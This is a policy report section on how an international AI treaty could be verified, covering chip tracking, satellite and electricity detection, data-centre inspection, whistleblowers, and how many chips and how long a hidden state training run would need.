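Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared site. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect this to be technically sufficient today. If tracking failed, governments could halt production by stopping only a handful of plants. States would have to reveal their factories' output and customers.

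Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the others are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Further work could probably identify many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located sites holding only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number in China at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

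Trade records can reveal even small shipments, but often slowly. In September 2026 C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, described 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy some 400 H100s. Government agencies may have known earlier, but the public learned of the oldest shipments up to three years after they were made.

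A chip could also report its location by exchanging signals with servers in known places, since the delay would show roughly how far away it was. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggested that the United States require foreign owners to use this method periodically to prove that their chips are not in China. The method reveals little besides a general location, but Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before states can rely on it.

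### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because a site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on an ordinary building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel.

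This limit comes from a single open study, in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all of the few smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult.

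Electricity records can help inspectors find hidden data centres, which draw steady power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Inspectors would need power companies to cooperate, and the state would have to reveal how much electricity large customers use. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to check one by one. Smaller ones are harder to pick out, because between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount.

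### Inside a declared data centre

Governments could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. It is much harder to find out what the chips are computing without giving foreign officials access to valuable models, data and code.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical methods:

- Security features built into the chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis.
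- Network taps intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors measure power use, for example, while inspectors rerun part of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust.

The sensors make it possible to account for a data centre's chip-hours. The total is fixed, so if declared work uses nearly all of them, too few remain for a banned training run.

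Some security features are already common in AI chips. But Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around all three methods until researchers make substantial progress, and note that chips that turned out to be insecure might need replacing. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor attached to existing chips, in less than two years. In 2026 the Institute for Progress was still recommending prototypes, test equipment and a fully verifiable data centre.

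Money is probably not the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a plan for a verified US–China deal, estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that each new data centre would cost 0.1% to 1% more. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the monitoring technology for the same plan would take one or two years to prepare. Alexander is not a neutral judge of this timeline, because he contributed some of the plan's text and has recommended grants to organisations building the technology.

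A simpler measure would limit how chips are connected. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of 128 chips but only very slow links to chips outside it. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, though inspectors would need physical access to the site.

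An agreement that permitted frontier models after safety tests would also require proof that the model in use was the one tested. Secure chips might run an agreed test without showing the model to inspectors. But passing the test would prove little if researchers did not know how to test for the dangerous ability. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluation as still in its early stages.

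### People and intelligence

Whistleblower programmes and interviews require no new technology and can reveal violations at chip factories, data centres or research groups. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, according to Scher and colleagues, so inspectors could keep in touch with many of them. A state would have to let its staff speak privately to outsiders and protect those who reported a violation.

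The chance that an insider will reveal a hidden project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. The scale of the Soviet programme stayed secret for years even though it had 65,000 staff, and an AI project with a few hundred carefully chosen staff would have fewer people who might talk.

If a state admits no inspectors, intelligence agencies can still watch it by intercepting communications or recruiting insiders. Their evidence is harder to share than inspectors' findings, because publishing it may expose the source. Other governments may also doubt it, since American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 turned out to be wrong.

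| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | What the state reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | New chips that go missing, owners of existing ones | Usable now, with gaps for existing chips | Factory output and customers |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | In use | Nothing by choice |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Usable if power companies cooperate | Customers' consumption |
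| On-site inspection | Missing or added chips at declared sites | Usable now | Locations, layout and chip counts |
| Security features in chips | What each chip is computing | Partly available, not yet secure enough | Traces of chip activity |
| Network taps and sensors | Work that does not match declarations | Needs development | Data traffic or physical measurements, analysed confidentially |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations of any kind | Usable now, with uncertain results | Access to staff |
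| National intelligence | Violations of any kind | In use, with uncertain results | Nothing by choice |

Baker and colleagues count six of these methods as separate layers of verification: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think each could in principle verify compliance on its own if states developed it fully. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. Combining layers helps most when their weaknesses differ. If two methods each had a 50% chance of finding a programme and their failures were unrelated, there would be a 75% chance that at least one would find it.

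### How many chips a hidden training run needs

The MIRI draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so an H100 might deliver an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its peak. At that rate, a run at the limit would take about 29,000 chip-days, so a thousand H100s would finish in about 29 days and a hundred in about nine and a half months.

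MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take two years, which implies chips about two and a half times as fast, probably because MIRI assumes less precise arithmetic. At that speed, a thousand chips would need 12 days. At either speed, the thousand-chip site would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the power draw at which satellites can reliably find a site.

By the same calculation, records at declared sites must account for nearly all chip use. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 3.65 million chip-days a year, and a single banned run would use less than 1% of them. Inspectors who could explain 95% of the centre's activity could still miss several banned runs.

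Training one model with 10²⁴ operations would not by itself create a new danger, because companies have already released dozens of models above that level. MIRI chose this low limit to leave a margin for better training methods. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set their bans at 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would take 100,000 chips about 290 days and draw around 100 megawatts, which would be hard to hide today.

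Better algorithms reduce these numbers every year. The table shows how many chips it would take to train an equally capable model in the same time if the required compute fell by a factor of 3 or 6 a year.

| Years of progress | 29-day run, 10²⁴ at the start: 3× a year | 29-day run: 6× a year | 290-day run, 10²⁷ at the start: 3× a year | 290-day run: 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
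| 1 | 333 | 167 | 33,300 | 16,700 |
| 2 | 111 | 28 | 11,100 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 37 | 5 | 3,700 | 460 |

The larger run would need fewer than 10,000 chips, roughly the fewest that satellites can detect, after about two years at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. Counting chips at the factory would still work, since it does not depend on the size of the site. But the number of unaccounted-for chips that inspectors could tolerate would shrink as fast as the number needed for the run.

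### Whether the compute needed would keep falling

By most estimates, AI algorithms become 2 to 6 times more efficient each year. A RAND report on protecting AI research secrets says that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 3 as a cautious figure and cites research that puts the rate for modern models at about 6.

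Estimates from directly comparing individual models vary even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of around 10. The researchers had little data and call this method quite unreliable. The range still matters to a treaty, because a tenfold reduction would take more than three years if the compute needed halved each year, but only one year at the median rate.

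A single rate of algorithmic progress may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, but for very small models the gain may have been only about 20 times, less than the gain from better hardware. Most of the measured progress at the scale of 2023 models came from two changes, the switch to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, a small secret project might benefit less from new algorithms than the average suggests, and progress could stall for years and then jump.

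#### The effect of a research ban

All these rates come from a period when thousands of researchers published freely and companies spent heavily on experiments. A research ban would probably slow progress, because fewer people would do the research and nobody could legally test ideas in very large runs. If a ban cut the rate from 3 times a year to 1.5, a tenfold reduction would take nearly six years instead of two.

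Some progress would continue, because AI companies already have unpublished methods and a state could use existing models to help with research. RAND warns that leaked or stolen insights could save a rival years of work. A hidden programme could also make secret discoveries, so inspectors would not know how many chips it still needed.

The AI Futures Project published its *Plan A* for a US–China deal in July 2026, and in a follow-up post it estimated how much a lack of chips slows research. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in which AI does the research) by a factor of six, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The group says most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. It lists the effect of banning large experiments as an open question.

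### Cheating members and states outside the agreement

A member that cheats has to deceive inspectors who are already in the country. The inspectors can compare its declarations with factory records, electricity use and what its staff tell them. If it refuses access, other members can treat the refusal as evidence of a violation, as states do with nuclear inspections. But a large member such as China or the United States would have plenty of skilled researchers and many chips to divert, and it could prepare before the agreement began.

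A state outside the agreement makes no declarations for the coalition to check, and the coalition could not demand its electricity records or interview its engineers. The coalition would have to rely mainly on satellites, trade records and spies. However, most such states cannot make advanced chips, so the coalition would know roughly how many they had bought. A state might also run its programme openly, and the problem would then be stopping it.

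In both cases, much depends on whether the programme can use existing chips. One that needed its own chip supply would have to build factories. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build secretly today. If algorithms improved enough for simpler chips to be useful, secret factories would become more feasible, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

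A programme that relies on existing chips avoids that delay, so Scher and colleagues insist on finding old chips as well as tracking new ones. They point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. They also think that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in late 2025, but that governments might build them as they recognised the strategic value of superintelligence. If they are right, there would be fewer such facilities to find under an early agreement than under a later one.

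### How long detection and completion would take

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what size of site searchers can find, but not how long the search would take. Past cases are only a loose guide to that. Illegal production of CFC-11 went on for about five years before scientists reported it, even though the gas escaped into air that anyone could sample.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors have the same chance of finding a hidden programme in every year that it runs.

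| Time the programme needs | Found in time at 10% a year | At 30% a year | At 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 1 year | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 years | 27% | 66% | 94% |
| 10 years | 65% | 97% | over 99% |

Inspectors would be very unlikely to catch a single month-long training run, but could have a good chance of catching a ten-year programme. A real project would take longer than its final training run, because it would first have to collect chips, prepare a site and develop its methods.

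The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting AI compute a year before a deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. According to Alexander, the project concluded that a programme with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

That conclusion is plausible if progress depends on compute as strongly as the group thinks. If every tenfold cut in compute makes research six times slower, a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would work about 26 times more slowly than one with all of it, or between 10 and 44 times using the 80% range. But no company has all of the world's compute, and the hidden project would be only about seven and a half times slower than an open project with a fifth of it. An intelligence explosion that took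 the open project one year would take the hidden one seven or eight, which is less than a decade but still a long time to stay hidden. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert programmes and that it remains substantially uncertain.

Even if a hidden programme needed years to produce an intelligence explosion, it could train one dangerous model much sooner. If the hidden 1.5% came from the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, the programme would have about 300,000. At the speed assumed above, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in a little over three months. They would draw about 300 megawatts, so searchers would probably notice them if they were all in one place.

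Open defiance would be easy to detect but hard to stop in time. If a member expelled the inspectors and used 200,000 chips at a declared site, other governments would know the same day. They would then have about five months to act before the training run finished.

After detecting a hidden programme, states would still need time to confirm the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out. More than ten years' warning was not enough to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.
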